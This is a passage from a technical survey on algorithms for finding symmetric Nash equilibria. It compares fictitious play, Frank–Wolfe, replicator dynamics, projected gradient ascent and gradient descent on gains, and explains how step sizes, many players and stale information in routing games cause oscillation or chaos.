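| 2 | 1 | 3, 5, 4 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 1 | 4, 5, 4 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 3 | 4, 5, 5 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6, 5, 5 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 3 | 6, 5, 6 | 0.171 |
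| 8 | 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

Fictitious play reaches the exact equilibrium at step 5 and leaves it at step 6. From then on it repeats actions 1, 3 and 2 in that order. In each cycle the regret rises from 0 to about 4/(3N), then to about 8/(3N), and returns to 0, where N is the number of steps. All three probabilities stay within 0.001 of one third after about 660 steps, and the regret stays below 0.001 after about 2,660. Replicator dynamics, with 3 added to every payoff, brings the regret below 0.001 in about 20 steps.

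Fictitious play reaches the equilibrium exactly only because the counts are whole numbers and the equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3. With a starting weight of 1, the counts begin at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Fictitious play again adds actions 1, 3 and 2 in turn, but the regret never reaches zero and stays between about 0.7/N and 2.2/N.

Whether this matters depends on the tolerance for regret. With a starting weight of 10, the regret after 1,000 steps is 0.0026, less than 0.05% of the range of payoffs, which many analysts would accept. Payoffs in this game change only gradually with the mixture, so small steps toward a corner are slow but don't ruin the result. They do more harm in games where a small change in the mixture changes payoffs a lot.

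Fictitious play also slows down as the number of actions grows, because each step can add at most one new action to the mixture. Suppose two players choose among A actions and each loses 1 if they match. The deviation payoff is u(a) = −σ(a), and the equilibrium is uniform over all A actions. If fictitious play starts on a single action, it uses at most t + 1 actions after t steps. While some action is unused, that action has payoff 0 and the average payoff is at most −1/(t + 1), so the regret is at least 1/(t + 1). With 100 actions, the regret after 50 steps is therefore at least about 0.02. Projected gradient ascent with step size 1 reaches the uniform mixture in one step, because it raises the probabilities of all the unused actions at once.

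### The same method in optimisation

Researchers in optimisation know these moves as the Frank–Wolfe or conditional gradient method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The connection holds when the deviation payoffs are the gradient of a single function F, so that ∂F/∂σ(a) = u(a) for every action. The 3-player example has such a function, because each action's payoff depends only on its own probability:

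F(σ) = Σ over a of a · σ(a) · (1 − σ(a))²

The same is true of every symmetric potential game, which is a game with a single function whose change equals the gain to any player who switches actions alone. F is then the expected value of that function divided by P. The gradient of F equals u apart from a term that is the same for all actions and so doesn't affect any decision.

The Frank–Wolfe method maximises F over the simplex. At the current mixture σ, it replaces F with a linear approximation and looks for the mixture τ that maximises Σ τ(a) · u(a). A linear function on a simplex is highest at a corner, so the answer is e(b), the best response. The method then moves part of the way there:

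σ ← σ + γ · (e(b) − σ)

With γ = 1/(t + 1) this is fictitious play, and with γ = 1 it is best-response iteration. The regret, u(b) − ū, also corresponds to a quantity that Frank–Wolfe researchers track, the largest possible value of Σ (τ(a) − σ(a)) · u(a) over τ. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (Lavigne and Pfeiffer, 2022) proves both correspondences for a class of mean-field games in continuous time.

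Frank–Wolfe is attractive mainly because it never has to project a point back onto the set of allowed solutions, which can take a lot of computation when the set is complicated. In symmetric games the solution is a list of A probabilities, for which projection takes almost no computation, so avoiding it helps little.

The method's speed of convergence is well understood, and *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (Pokutta, 2026) surveys the known rates. If F is smooth and concave, the shortfall from its maximum falls at least as fast as 1/t, and no better general guarantee is possible. The standard example that shows this limit minimises the sum of squared probabilities over the simplex. This is the matching game above, considered only while some actions are still unused.

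The guarantee improves when the equilibrium uses every action. *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms* (Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski, 2012) studies how to reach a target point μ. On the simplex this is a two-player game with u(a) = μ(a) − σ(a), where an action pays more the further it is below its target share. With steps of 1/(t + 1), the distance to the target is at most a constant divided by t, as in the 3-player example. The constant grows as the target approaches the edge of the simplex, so the guarantee is much weaker for an equilibrium that gives some action a very small probability than for a uniform one.

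If the equilibrium mixes some actions and leaves out others, it lies inside an edge or face of the simplex, and the path zigzags. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that as the mixture approaches the face, the direction to the equilibrium points at none of the corners, so the method has to move in progressively worse directions. Wolfe showed in 1970 that, under mild conditions, the shortfall in F then cannot shrink faster than about 1/t, even with the best step length each time, a result that *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) restates. According to Pokutta, step sizes fixed in advance, like those of fictitious play, can reach a shortfall of order 1/t² once the run has settled on the right set of actions, if F curves enough. Near the equilibrium, F falls off with the square of the distance, so even this faster rate leaves the mixture about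 1/t away.

All these rates assume that F is concave. When it is not, fictitious play can take exponentially long, as *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) shows.

### Why raising several actions helps less than expected

Iterated better response also uses the size of the gains, yet Wiedenbeck and Brinkman found that it follows nearly the same path as fictitious play. Writing G for the sum of all the gains, the update is

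σ ← σ + G / (1 + G) · (g / G − σ)

The rule moves towards the mixture g/G, which divides all probability among the above-average actions. Some action in use always has a payoff no higher than average, so g/G gives it probability zero. The target is therefore always on the boundary of the simplex, while an equilibrium that uses every action is in the interior. When only one action is above average, as at the start of the 3-player example, the target is the same corner that fictitious play moves towards. When two are, the target is a point on the edge between them, which is why the path can bend.

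The step lengths differ more than the directions. In iterated better response, the fraction G/(1 + G) shrinks as the gains shrink, which ought to let the rule settle, but it also depends on the units of the payoffs. In the 3-player example, the rule never settles. After a few steps, the probability of action 3 alternates between about 0.24 and 0.52, and the regret stays near 0.6. Fictitious play does far better on the same game. Dividing all payoffs by ten shortens the steps of iterated better response, and its error then shrinks by a roughly constant fraction each time. The size of the gains is useful only if the step length suits the scale of the payoffs.

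### When the loss does no harm

Suppose that everyone playing action b is a strict equilibrium, meaning that b has a higher payoff than any other action when all other players choose b. Payoffs vary continuously with the mixture, so b is also the best response to every mixture close enough to this equilibrium. From such a mixture, best-response iteration reaches the equilibrium in one step and stays there. Fictitious play moves straight toward it but more slowly, with the total probability on other actions falling in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of steps.

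Markakis and Santorinaios prove the corresponding facts for two-player zero-sum games. A unique best response remains best after a small enough step. As long as neither player's best response changes, a step of length η multiplies the sum of their regrets by exactly 1 − η, so with η = 1/(t + 1) the sum halves each time the number of steps doubles.

In some games, best-response iteration doesn't even need to start near the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is best whatever the other player does. Magnino and colleagues constructed a mean-field game in which players either stay where they are or pay a cost to switch places, with a small penalty for crowding. If switching costs more than a player could save by avoiding crowds, staying is always best, and best-response iteration finds the equilibrium immediately. They advise analysts to try best-response iteration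 first on any new game, since a more sophisticated method may add nothing.

The loss also depends on having a finite list of actions. In Lavigne and Pfeiffer's games, players choose a velocity at each moment, and the cost of moving rises steeply enough with speed that there is always a single best velocity. A small change in the crowd then changes that velocity only slightly, so the best response carries much more information than it would if it only picked one action from a finite list. In these games, fictitious play brings the total cost to within order 1/k of its minimum after k steps. Even with continuous choices, replacing the whole crowd with its best response at each iteration can diverge, according to *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025).

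## How updates that follow payoff gradients work

Fictitious play moves away from a mixed equilibrium because its step size depends on how long it has been running, not on the payoffs. Replicator dynamics and projected gradient ascent change the mixture in proportion to payoff differences, so their updates shrink to zero when every action in use has the same payoff. Gradient descent on gains works differently and fails in different games.

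### One player's gradient, followed by everyone

The deviation payoff vector u is the gradient of one player's expected payoff with respect to its own mixture, with the other players' mixtures held fixed. Replicator dynamics and projected gradient ascent both use this one-player gradient to update a mixture that all P players share.

The gradient of the average payoff ū, which everyone earns when everyone moves together, differs from u. Its entry for action b is u(b) plus Σ σ(a) · ∂u(a)/∂σ(b), which accounts for the effect of the move on the other players. In the 3-player example at (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), u is (0.63, −0.50, −0.36) and the gradient of ū is (0.29, −1.50, −2.28). Following the gradient of ū means maximising the group's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, this leads to cooperation, while following u leads to the equilibrium, where both players defect.

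The two directions agree when all players always receive the same payoff, because the gradient of ū is then P times u. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that, as a consequence, any mixture in these common-payoff games that no small shared change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all players could raise the shared payoff by shifting a tiny amount of probability to it, because for a small enough shift, the chance that exactly one player's choice changes is far larger than the chance that several do.

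### Two ways to measure a step

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance is measured. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, derive both rules from one problem, which is to choose z to maximise the gain Σ u(a) · z(a) minus a penalty for moving. Here z(a) is the rate at which the probability of action a changes, and the rates add up to zero.

With the ordinary squared distance, the penalty is ½ Σ z(a)². Setting the derivative to zero gives z(a) = u(a) − μ, where μ must be the unweighted mean of the payoffs for the rates to add up to zero. This is the continuous-time form of projected gradient ascent.

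With the penalty ½ Σ z(a)²/σ(a), the same calculation gives z(a) = σ(a) · (u(a) − μ), where μ must equal the weighted average ū. This is replicator dynamics. The underlying distance is the Shahshahani metric, which Shahshahani introduced in 1979. It penalizes changes to rare actions more heavily, so the penalty for moving an action's probability by 0.01 is fifty times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5.

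In the example, ordinary distance gives the direction (0.71, −0.42, −0.28) and the Shahshahani metric gives (0.096, −0.085, −0.012). Both raise action 1, but replicator dynamics takes almost all of the increase from action 2 because action 3's payoff is close to the average. Best-response rules fit the same scheme without the penalty on movement. The best z that stays in the simplex is then the jump to the corner, e(b) − σ.

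The choice of distance matters most at the edge of the simplex. Replicator dynamics changes smoothly there and never alters the set of actions in use, while projected gradient ascent can repeatedly drop an action and pick it up again. Projected gradient ascent rests only at Nash equilibria, whereas replicator dynamics also rests wherever all the actions in use have the same payoff. However, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that, in the long run, replicator dynamics always eliminates an action whose payoff is lower than some other action's whatever the other players do. They note that projected gradient ascent does not always do so.

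### Climbing the potential

In a potential game, u is the gradient of a function F, so F rises at the rate Σ u(a) · z(a). Under projected gradient ascent, this rate is the sum of squared differences between the payoffs and their mean. Under replicator dynamics, it is Σ σ(a) · (u(a) − ū)², the variance of payoffs across the players. Both rates are nonnegative, so in continuous time both rules increase F until the actions in use have equal payoffs. Biologists knew the replicator version first. Kimura showed in 1958 that natural selection raises a population's fitness as fast as possible, given a suitable limit on the size of the change.

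In the 3-player example, F is 0.763 at the starting mixture and reaches its maximum, 0.889, at the uniform equilibrium. One step of replicator dynamics, with 3 added to every payoff, raises F to 0.800, and one step of projected gradient ascent with step size 0.1 raises it to 0.827. Best-response iteration lowers it to 0. Finite steps are guaranteed to increase F only if they are small enough, which is harder to ensure in large populations.

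### Why the steps settle at a mixed equilibrium

Near the uniform equilibrium of the example, write e(a) for the difference between σ(a) and one third. The payoff slopes there are −2, −4 and −6, so u(a) is approximately −2a · e(a), and the average ū is approximately −(2/3) · Σ b · e(b). Replicator dynamics with payoffs raised by 3 adds σ(a) · (u(a) − ū)/(ū + 3) to each probability. Since σ(a) is close to one third and ū + 3 is close to 3, the new error is

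e′(a) = e(a) − (2a/9) · e(a) + (2/27) · Σ over b of b · e(b)

The payoff differences are proportional to the error, so the correction is too, and each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The three errors add up to zero, so they can vary in only two independent directions. An error in the proportions (−1, 0.73, 0.27) shrinks by a factor of 0.684 per step, and one in the proportions (−0.27, −0.73, 1) shrinks by a factor of 0.427. The slow direction mostly moves probability between actions 1 and 2, whose payoffs change least with crowding. Even in this direction, the error falls a thousandfold in about 18 steps. Fictitious play's error falls only as 1/N, so the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many steps as it has already made.

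Near this equilibrium, replicator dynamics with k added to every payoff behaves like projected gradient ascent with step size 1/(3k), because all three probabilities are equal and the distances used by the two methods differ only by a constant factor.

| Rule | Setting | Slower direction | Other direction | Steps for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | payoffs raised by 3 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 18 |
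| Replicator dynamics | payoffs raised by 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 215 |
| Projected gradient ascent | step size 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 21 |
| Projected gradient ascent | step size 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 6 |
| Projected gradient ascent | step size 0.4 | −0.14 | −1.06 | never |

A negative factor means the step overshoots to the other side, and a factor below −1 means it lands further away than it started. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman rescale every game so that its lowest payoff is just above zero, which here has the same effect as raising payoffs by 3. This gives the largest step replicator dynamics can take while all payoffs stay nonnegative.

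For the updates to converge, the steps must shrink and also point in the right direction. The relevant condition on direction is evolutionary stability. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2022) defines σ* as stable, in games with infinitely many players, if Σ (σ(a) − σ*(a)) · u(a) is negative for every other mixture σ close to σ*. This means that actions over-used relative to σ* have lower payoffs, on balance, than under-used ones. Any strict local maximum of a potential has this property.

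The condition does its work in one line for each rule. Under projected gradient ascent, half the squared distance to σ* changes at exactly the rate Σ (σ(a) − σ*(a)) · u(a), as long as every action is in use. Under replicator dynamics, the relative entropy Σ σ*(a) · log(σ*(a)/σ(a)), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, changes at the same rate. In the 3-player example that rate works out as

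−3 · Σ over a of a · (σ(a) − 1/3)² · (1 − σ(a))

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium itself. In continuous time, replicator dynamics therefore reaches the uniform mixture from every start that uses all three actions. In rock-paper-scissors the corresponding sum is exactly zero, and replicator dynamics circles the equilibrium. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) shows that a version that first passes the payoffs through a dynamic filter does converge there, if it starts close enough.

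Updates that follow payoff gradients move away from some mixed equilibria. Take a two-player game in which both players get 1 if they both pick action 1, 10 if they both pick action 2, and nothing otherwise. Let s be the probability that each player picks action 1. The expected payoff is s for action 1 and 10(1 − s) for action 2, so the two are equal at s = 10/11, which is an equilibrium. If s is slightly higher, action 1 has the higher payoff and its probability rises further. Near this equilibrium, replicator dynamics and projected gradient ascent both speed up as they move away from it.

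### Players who update separately

All these calculations assume that every player has the same mixture at every step. The dynamics change if each player keeps its own. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) studied two players with two actions each, who follow the gradients of their own payoffs in very small steps. Either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or they move around an ellipse forever and the players' average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium.

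The ellipses require that one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, as in Matching Pennies, so they cannot occur in a symmetric game. Let α and β be the two players' probabilities of action 1, and let r(i, j) be the payoff to a player who picks i against j. Away from the boundary the equations for a symmetric game are

dα/dt = wβ − q and dβ/dt = wα − q

with w = r(1,1) + r(2,2) − r(1,2) − r(2,1) and q = r(2,2) − r(1,2). Subtracting them shows that the difference α − β changes at the rate −w(α − β). If w is negative, as in chicken, the sum α + β settles at its equilibrium value while any difference between the players grows. Two drivers who start with exactly the same mixture reach the mixed equilibrium. If they start even slightly apart, one ends up swerving and the other going straight.

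*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) proves the same split for finite steps of multiplicative weights. In games like chicken, unequal starts lead to one of the two pure equilibria at any step size. Equal starts lead to the mixed equilibrium if the step size is below 8/(|ε₁| + |ε₂|), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the payoff advantages of action 1 over action 2 against an opponent who plays action 1 and action 2, respectively. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any step size below 2 meets this condition. Wang and colleagues also give an example with a step size above the limit, in which the players alternate between two mixed strategies, neither of them an equilibrium.

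With more players and actions, a mixed equilibrium that attracts in some directions must repel in others. So and Ma (2025) explain in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* that a player's payoff gradient does not depend on its own mixture, so the matrix of derivatives has only zeros in its diagonal blocks and its eigenvalues add up to zero. When the players in the 3-player example update separately, there are six independent directions. The two in which all players move together have eigenvalues of −2.85 and −5.15, and the four in which players move apart have 1.42 twice and 2.58 twice, for a total of zero. Under replicator dynamics with 3 added to every payoff, small differences between players grow by 16% to 29% per step. The players normally end up on three different actions and earn 1, 2 and 3, while each earns 0 at the mixed equilibrium.

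So and Ma show that separate learners who use smoothed best responses can still approach a mixed equilibrium if the eigenvalues at and near it are purely imaginary for every weighting of the players' payoff gradients. The error then falls at a rate of about 1/√T over T steps. Making all players share one mixture removes the repelling directions, which is why local convergence in the table is so much faster. A symmetric equilibrium found this way may therefore be a poor prediction of what independent learners will play. In random common-payoff games with two to five players, Emmons and colleagues found that the best shared strategy was mixed in 36% to 60% of cases. In those cases, a small joint change that treats players differently can improve on it.

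### Where replicator dynamics stops short

Replicator dynamics multiplies each action's current probability by a factor, so an action that starts at probability zero stays there. In the 3-player example, a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0) converges to (0.58, 0.42, 0). Actions 1 and 2 both have a payoff of −0.31 there, so the probabilities stop changing, although a player who switched to action 3 would get 3. The regret is 3.31, in a game whose payoffs run from −3 to 3. Projected gradient ascent with step size 0.1 gives action 3 a probability of 0.225 in its first step from (0.5, 0.5, 0).

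A tiny positive probability is enough to avoid the trap. Near (0.58, 0.42, 0), the probability of action 3 grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step, so it takes about 14 steps to rise from one in a million to a tenth. A run that starts with every action in use can only converge to an equilibrium, because the probability of any action with an above-average payoff near the end point would be growing and could not fall to zero. But if the neglected action is only slightly better than average, this growth can be slow, and a run with a fixed number of steps may stop near a resting point that is not an equilibrium.

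A separate problem is that basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium, can differ in size. In the game with payoffs 1 and 10, replicator dynamics reaches "everyone picks action 1" only from starts with s above 10/11, about 9% of the range. Starts below 10/11 lead to action 2, and a start at exactly 10/11 stays at the mixed equilibrium. Uneven basins probably also explain why some equilibria attracted no replicator runs in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's tests. *Agentic Markets* (2025) proves that, from some starting points, gradient-based learning can miss a game's only strict equilibrium, one where each player has a unique best action.

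### Descending the gains instead

Gradient descent on G, the sum of positive gains, treats attracting and repelling equilibria alike because G is zero at every equilibrium. In the game with payoffs 1 and 10, G equals s(10 − 11s) below the mixed equilibrium and (1 − s)(11s − 10) above it. Small downhill steps lead to action 2 if s starts below 0.45, to action 1 if it starts above 0.95, and to the mixed equilibrium if it starts in between. Half of all starting points therefore lead to the mixed equilibrium, which replicator dynamics practically never finds. This is a likely reason the two methods found different equilibria in the same games.

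To compute the derivatives this method needs, the program multiplies each configuration's contribution to the payoffs by c(b)/σ(b) for every action b. This produces A × A numbers, where replicator dynamics needs A. The extra computation is the main reason for the method's tenfold slowdown, which made it impractical with older data structures, according to Wiedenbeck and Brinkman.

A step downhill can also leave the simplex. From (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), a step of size 0.2 would give (0.84, 0.20, −0.06), which isn't a probability distribution. The projection subtracts one constant from all entries and replaces any negative results with zero, choosing the constant so that the rest add up to 1. This gives (0.82, 0.18, 0). Unlike replicator dynamics, the method can give action 3 positive probability again on the next step.

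The method's steps do not shrink near a mixed equilibrium. Close to the uniform mixture in the 3-player example, the gains are proportional to the error, so G is as steep near the equilibrium as further out. The gradient there has a length between 2.5 and 4.1 along the simplex, so a step size of 0.05 moves the mixture by at least 0.12 each time. In the run that began at (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the regret fell to 0.32 after one step but then rose to 0.52 and 0.84. An analyst has to use a very small step size or reduce it over time, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's code accepts either a fixed step size or a schedule. In this respect the method resembles fictitious play more than replicator dynamics. Minimising the sum of squared gains would avoid the difficulty, since its gradient shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

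A smaller step does not help with local minima. Consider three players and two actions. Action 2 always pays 0. Action 1 pays 3 if the other two players choose the same action as each other, and −2 if they split. If each player picks action 1 with probability s, action 1 pays 3 − 10s(1 − s), which is never below 0.5. Action 1 is therefore the better choice against every mixture, and the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to pick it. Best-response iteration finds this in one step, and replicator dynamics finds it from any start that uses action 1 at all. But

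G(s) = (1 − s)(3 − 10s(1 − s))

falls from 3 at s = 0 to 0.24 at s = 0.56, rises to 0.28 at s = 0.77, and only then falls to zero. Small steps from any start below 0.77 end at s = 0.56, where the regret is 0.24. Raising s from there makes the other two players more likely to agree, which increases the advantage of action 1 faster than it reduces the number of players who miss out on it.

The difficulty is general. *ApproxED* (2023) points out that regret is zero exactly at equilibria, so finding an equilibrium means finding a global minimum of regret. According to *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022), this problem belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general, and a realistic aim is a stationary point, where no small change reduces regret. Algorithms can find such a point in polynomial time, but it is an approximate equilibrium only to the extent that its regret is small.

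### Restarts and the regret filter

Neither method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but a single calculation of the deviation payoffs is enough to check whether it has. This check rejects any bad mixture, so a failed run only wastes time. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman save time by computing the payoffs for a whole batch of runs at once on a graphics processor. The saving is largest in small games, because in a large game a single mixture already keeps the processor busy.

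Emmons and colleagues measured how much restarts help. They generated 100 random common-payoff games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, then ran replicator dynamics and a standard local optimiser ten times each on every game. A single run found the best known solution up to 93% of the time in small games but as little as 24% in the hardest settings. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. The two methods' success rates differed by only a few percentage points. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the best known solution was the best result of the 20 runs, and all of them may have missed a better one.

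The number of restarts needed depends on the size of the smallest basin. Ten random starts miss an equilibrium with a 9% basin about 39% of the time, and a hundred almost never miss it. A hundred starts still miss an equilibrium with a 1% basin 37% of the time. Replicator dynamics cannot find a repelling equilibrium however often it restarts, which is a good reason to run gradient descent on gains as well, despite the computation it takes.

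As the number of actions grows, a given number of starting points quickly becomes a sparser sample of the possible mixes. With three actions, a grid that divides probability into twelfths has 91 points. With six actions, a grid that divides it only into quarters already has 126, and each of those points uses at most four actions. Replicator dynamics never adds an action that starts with zero probability, so it could not reach an equilibrium that uses all six unless the analyst adjusted the starting points to give every action some probability.

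## Why more players make payoffs steeper and updates overshoot

In the 3-player example, replicator dynamics and projected gradient ascent settled at the mixed equilibrium only if their steps were small enough. The faster payoffs change with the mixture, the smaller the steps must be. In some games this rate of change grows with the number of players, so a step size that works for ten players fails for a thousand.

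### How a threshold becomes a steep slope

The El Farol game is named after a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. Each player either goes to the bar or stays at home, and has n = P − 1 opponents, where n is assumed to be even. Staying always pays 1/2. Going pays 1 if fewer than half of the opponents go, 0 if more than half go, and 1/2 if exactly half go. If every player goes with probability p, going pays more on average than staying when p < 1/2 and less when p > 1/2, so the only symmetric equilibrium is p = 1/2.

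If each of n opponents goes with probability p, the number who go averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). At p = 1/2 this is 5 people out of 100, or 50 out of 10,000, so the typical deviation falls from 5% of the opponents to 0.5%. With 100 opponents, the average payoff from going is still 0.16 at p = 0.55, because the bar is sometimes half empty by chance. With 10,000 opponents, it has already fallen to 0.16 at p = 0.505.

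Let U(p) be the deviation payoff of going, and v(k) the payoff when exactly k opponents go. Differentiating the sum over configurations and collecting terms gives

dU/dp = n · E[v(Y + 1) − v(Y)]

where Y is the number of people who go among n − 1 opponents and E is the average over Y. When p rises, each of the n opponents becomes slightly more likely to go, and this matters only to the extent that one more person changes the payoff. In El Farol, one more person lowers the payoff by 1/2, and only if the others split almost evenly. Two such splits count, and near p = 1/2 each has a probability of about 1/√(2πnp(1 − p)). Leaving out the minus sign, the slope is therefore

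L ≈ n / √(2πnp(1 − p)) = √(n / (2πp(1 − p)))

Each opponent's chance of tipping the outcome falls as 1/√n, but there are n opponents, so the payoff slope grows as √n. At the threshold, the slope is about 8 with 100 opponents and 80 with 10,000. If the bar became unpleasant when nine tenths of the crowd attended instead of half, these slopes would be 13 and 133.

In many games, payoffs do not get steeper as the number of players grows. If the payoff changes smoothly with the fraction of opponents who go, one more opponent changes it by an amount of order 1/n, which cancels the factor n. For example, if going pays 1 − k/n, then U(p) = 1 − p, and the slope has magnitude 1 for any number of players.

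| Payoff for going | Effect of one more opponent | Slope, 100 opponents | Slope, 10,000 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with the fraction who go | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Drops at a threshold (El Farol) | 1/2, but rarely | 8 | 80 |
| Falls by 1 for each person who goes | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Rescaling all payoffs to a fixed range, as Wiedenbeck and Brinkman do before solving a game, makes the last row the same as the first. Rescaling doesn't help with the threshold, because the payoffs there already span 0 to 1.

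### Step-size limits in El Farol

Best-response iteration fails in this game with any number of players. If p starts below one half, everyone goes to the bar, then no one does, then everyone does again, and the regret is 1/2, the highest possible, each time.

Fictitious play overshoots by less and less. From p = 0.1 with a starting weight of 1, p moves to 0.55, 0.37, 0.525 and 0.42. Near the equilibrium, each step changes p by about 1/(2N), where N is the starting weight plus the number of steps, so the error in p is at most about that size. The regret near p = 1/2 is half the payoff difference between going and staying, or L/2 times the error, so it is at most about L/(4N). Getting the regret below 0.001 takes about 2,000 steps with 100 opponents and 20,000 with 10,000. In the larger game, an error of 0.02 after 25 steps is four standard deviations of the crowd size, and the regret is still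 about 0.25.

This dependence on L comes entirely from the finite steps. The El Farol game penalises crowding, so the 1/t guarantee for continuous-time fictitious play applies to it at any slope.

Projected gradient ascent with step size η moves p by η/2 times the payoff difference. Near the equilibrium, that difference is L times the error in p, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηL/2. The rule converges if η is below 4/L and diverges if η is above it. A step size of 0.1 works up to about 2,500 opponents. With 10,000 opponents, p eventually jumps between 0.488 and 0.512. Both values are close to the equilibrium, but the regret at each is about 0.25.

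With a well-chosen step size, the rule is still much faster than fictitious play. At η = 2/L and 10,000 opponents, it takes fewer than 70 steps from p = 0.1, and almost all of them cross the flat region where the payoff from going is close to 1. The same calculation gives the limits for three more rules.

| Rule | Error multiplied by | Limit, 100 opponents | Limit, 10,000 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
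| Projected gradient ascent, step size η | 1 − ηL/2 | η below 0.5 | η below 0.05 |
| Multiplicative weights, step size η | 1 − ηL/4 | η below 1 | η below 0.1 |
| Replicator dynamics, payoffs raised by k | 1 − L/(2 + 4k) | k above 0.5 | k above 9.5 |
| Iterated better response | 1 − L/4 | barely converges | diverges |

In El Farol, replicator dynamics with k = 0 diverges once there are more than about 25 opponents, even though the lowest payoff is already zero and raising the payoffs might seem unnecessary. With 100 opponents, a run from p = 0.45 goes to 0.58, drops to 0.13 and takes three steps to climb past one half again. The rule found several equilibria in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's 100-player random games, where the lowest payoff is also close to zero, so payoffs near those equilibria were presumably less steep than in El Farol. A larger k is safer for a game with thresholds.

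Gradient descent on gains takes steps that do not shrink near a mixed equilibrium. In El Farol, their length there is ηL/4, so the method can leave regret as high as ηL²/8. Since L² grows in proportion to n, a hundred times as many players require a step size a hundred times smaller to keep this regret from growing, whereas projected gradient ascent needs one only ten times smaller.

### Routing on old information

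Drivers and internet routers often choose paths using delays measured some time ago. Everyone who reconsiders between two measurements sees the same figures, so a batch of players moves at once, much as in one step of an update rule.

*Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) models this with a very large number of agents, each sending a negligible amount of traffic. Agents reconsider their routes at random times, using a bulletin board that shows the delays on every link and is updated only at regular intervals. If agents always switch to the better route, traffic oscillates no matter how often the board is updated.

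For example, suppose that there are two identical routes, each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average, and the board changes every T units. Between two changes, a fraction q = 1 − e^(−T) of agents reconsiders, and they all pick the route that the board shows as faster. Each route's share of traffic eventually alternates between 1/2 − q/(4 − 2q) and 1/2 + q/(4 − 2q). These shares are 27% and 73% with T = 1, and 47.5% and 52.5% with T = 0.1. Updating the board more often makes the swings smaller but does not eliminate them.

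Fischer and Vöcking's remedy is a smooth policy, under which an agent switches only with a probability that depends on how much delay it would save. Traffic then converges to an equilibrium as long as the board is updated often enough. Their conference version identifies steep delay functions and old information as the two things that make oscillation hard to avoid. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) states more exactly that the rate at which agents switch must fall in inverse proportion to the maximum slope and to the time between updates. This is another form of the limit η < 4/L.

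Fischer also found that, with a suitable way of sampling alternative routes, the time to reach an approximate equilibrium grows only logarithmically with the slope. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in delay for a one percent change in traffic, limits the speed instead. This result helps when delay grows like a low power of traffic, but not in El Farol, where the elasticity of the cost of going (1 minus the payoff) equals L at the equilibrium.

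Delay plays a similar role in other traffic models. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) studies internet hosts choosing between paths and notes that up-to-date information about path costs guarantees convergence, whereas outdated information can cause lasting oscillation. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulates individual cars on a two-lane freeway with a stalled vehicle in one lane and a slower bypass alongside. Whenever congestion led drivers who followed travel-time reports to take the bypass, oscillations developed and travel times on the two routes did not become equal.

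### Cycles and chaos at a fixed step size

Even two players can cross the step-size limit if the step is long enough. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, analysed two players who each choose one of two identical links, where the cost of a link is half the number of players on it. The slope L is 1 in this game, so the limit for multiplicative weights is η = 8. At η = 10, almost every start in which both players use the same mixture leads to a permanent alternation, with each player's probability of choosing the first link jumping between about 0.145 and 0.855. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare this to the back-and-forth of simultaneous best responses. When one link costs 1.4 times as much as the other and η = 40, the game has cycles of every length and also chaos, meaning that uncountably many starting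 points lead to runs that keep coming arbitrarily close to one another and then separating again.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, showed that adding players has the same effect as lengthening the step. In their basic model, a continuum of commuters with total demand N chooses between two roads, and the cost of each road is proportional to the traffic on it. These costs belong in the last row of the table of slopes, since every extra car adds a fixed amount. With the two cost coefficients scaled to add up to 1, the slope is N, and the equilibrium repels if

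Nη > 2 / (b(1 − b))

where b is the first road's equilibrium share. For identical roads the limit is 8, as in the two-player game. At η = 0.01, trouble starts at a demand of 800. Above the limit, all but countably many starts lead to a two-step swing, and as N grows, nearly all the commuters end up on the same road, switching together every day. Their average cost approaches twice the optimum, although the equilibrium itself is optimal. When the roads differ, a large enough demand always produces chaos. With b = 0.7, the limit is 9.5, and Chotibut and colleagues' plots show cycles of two and then four steps before chaos sets in.

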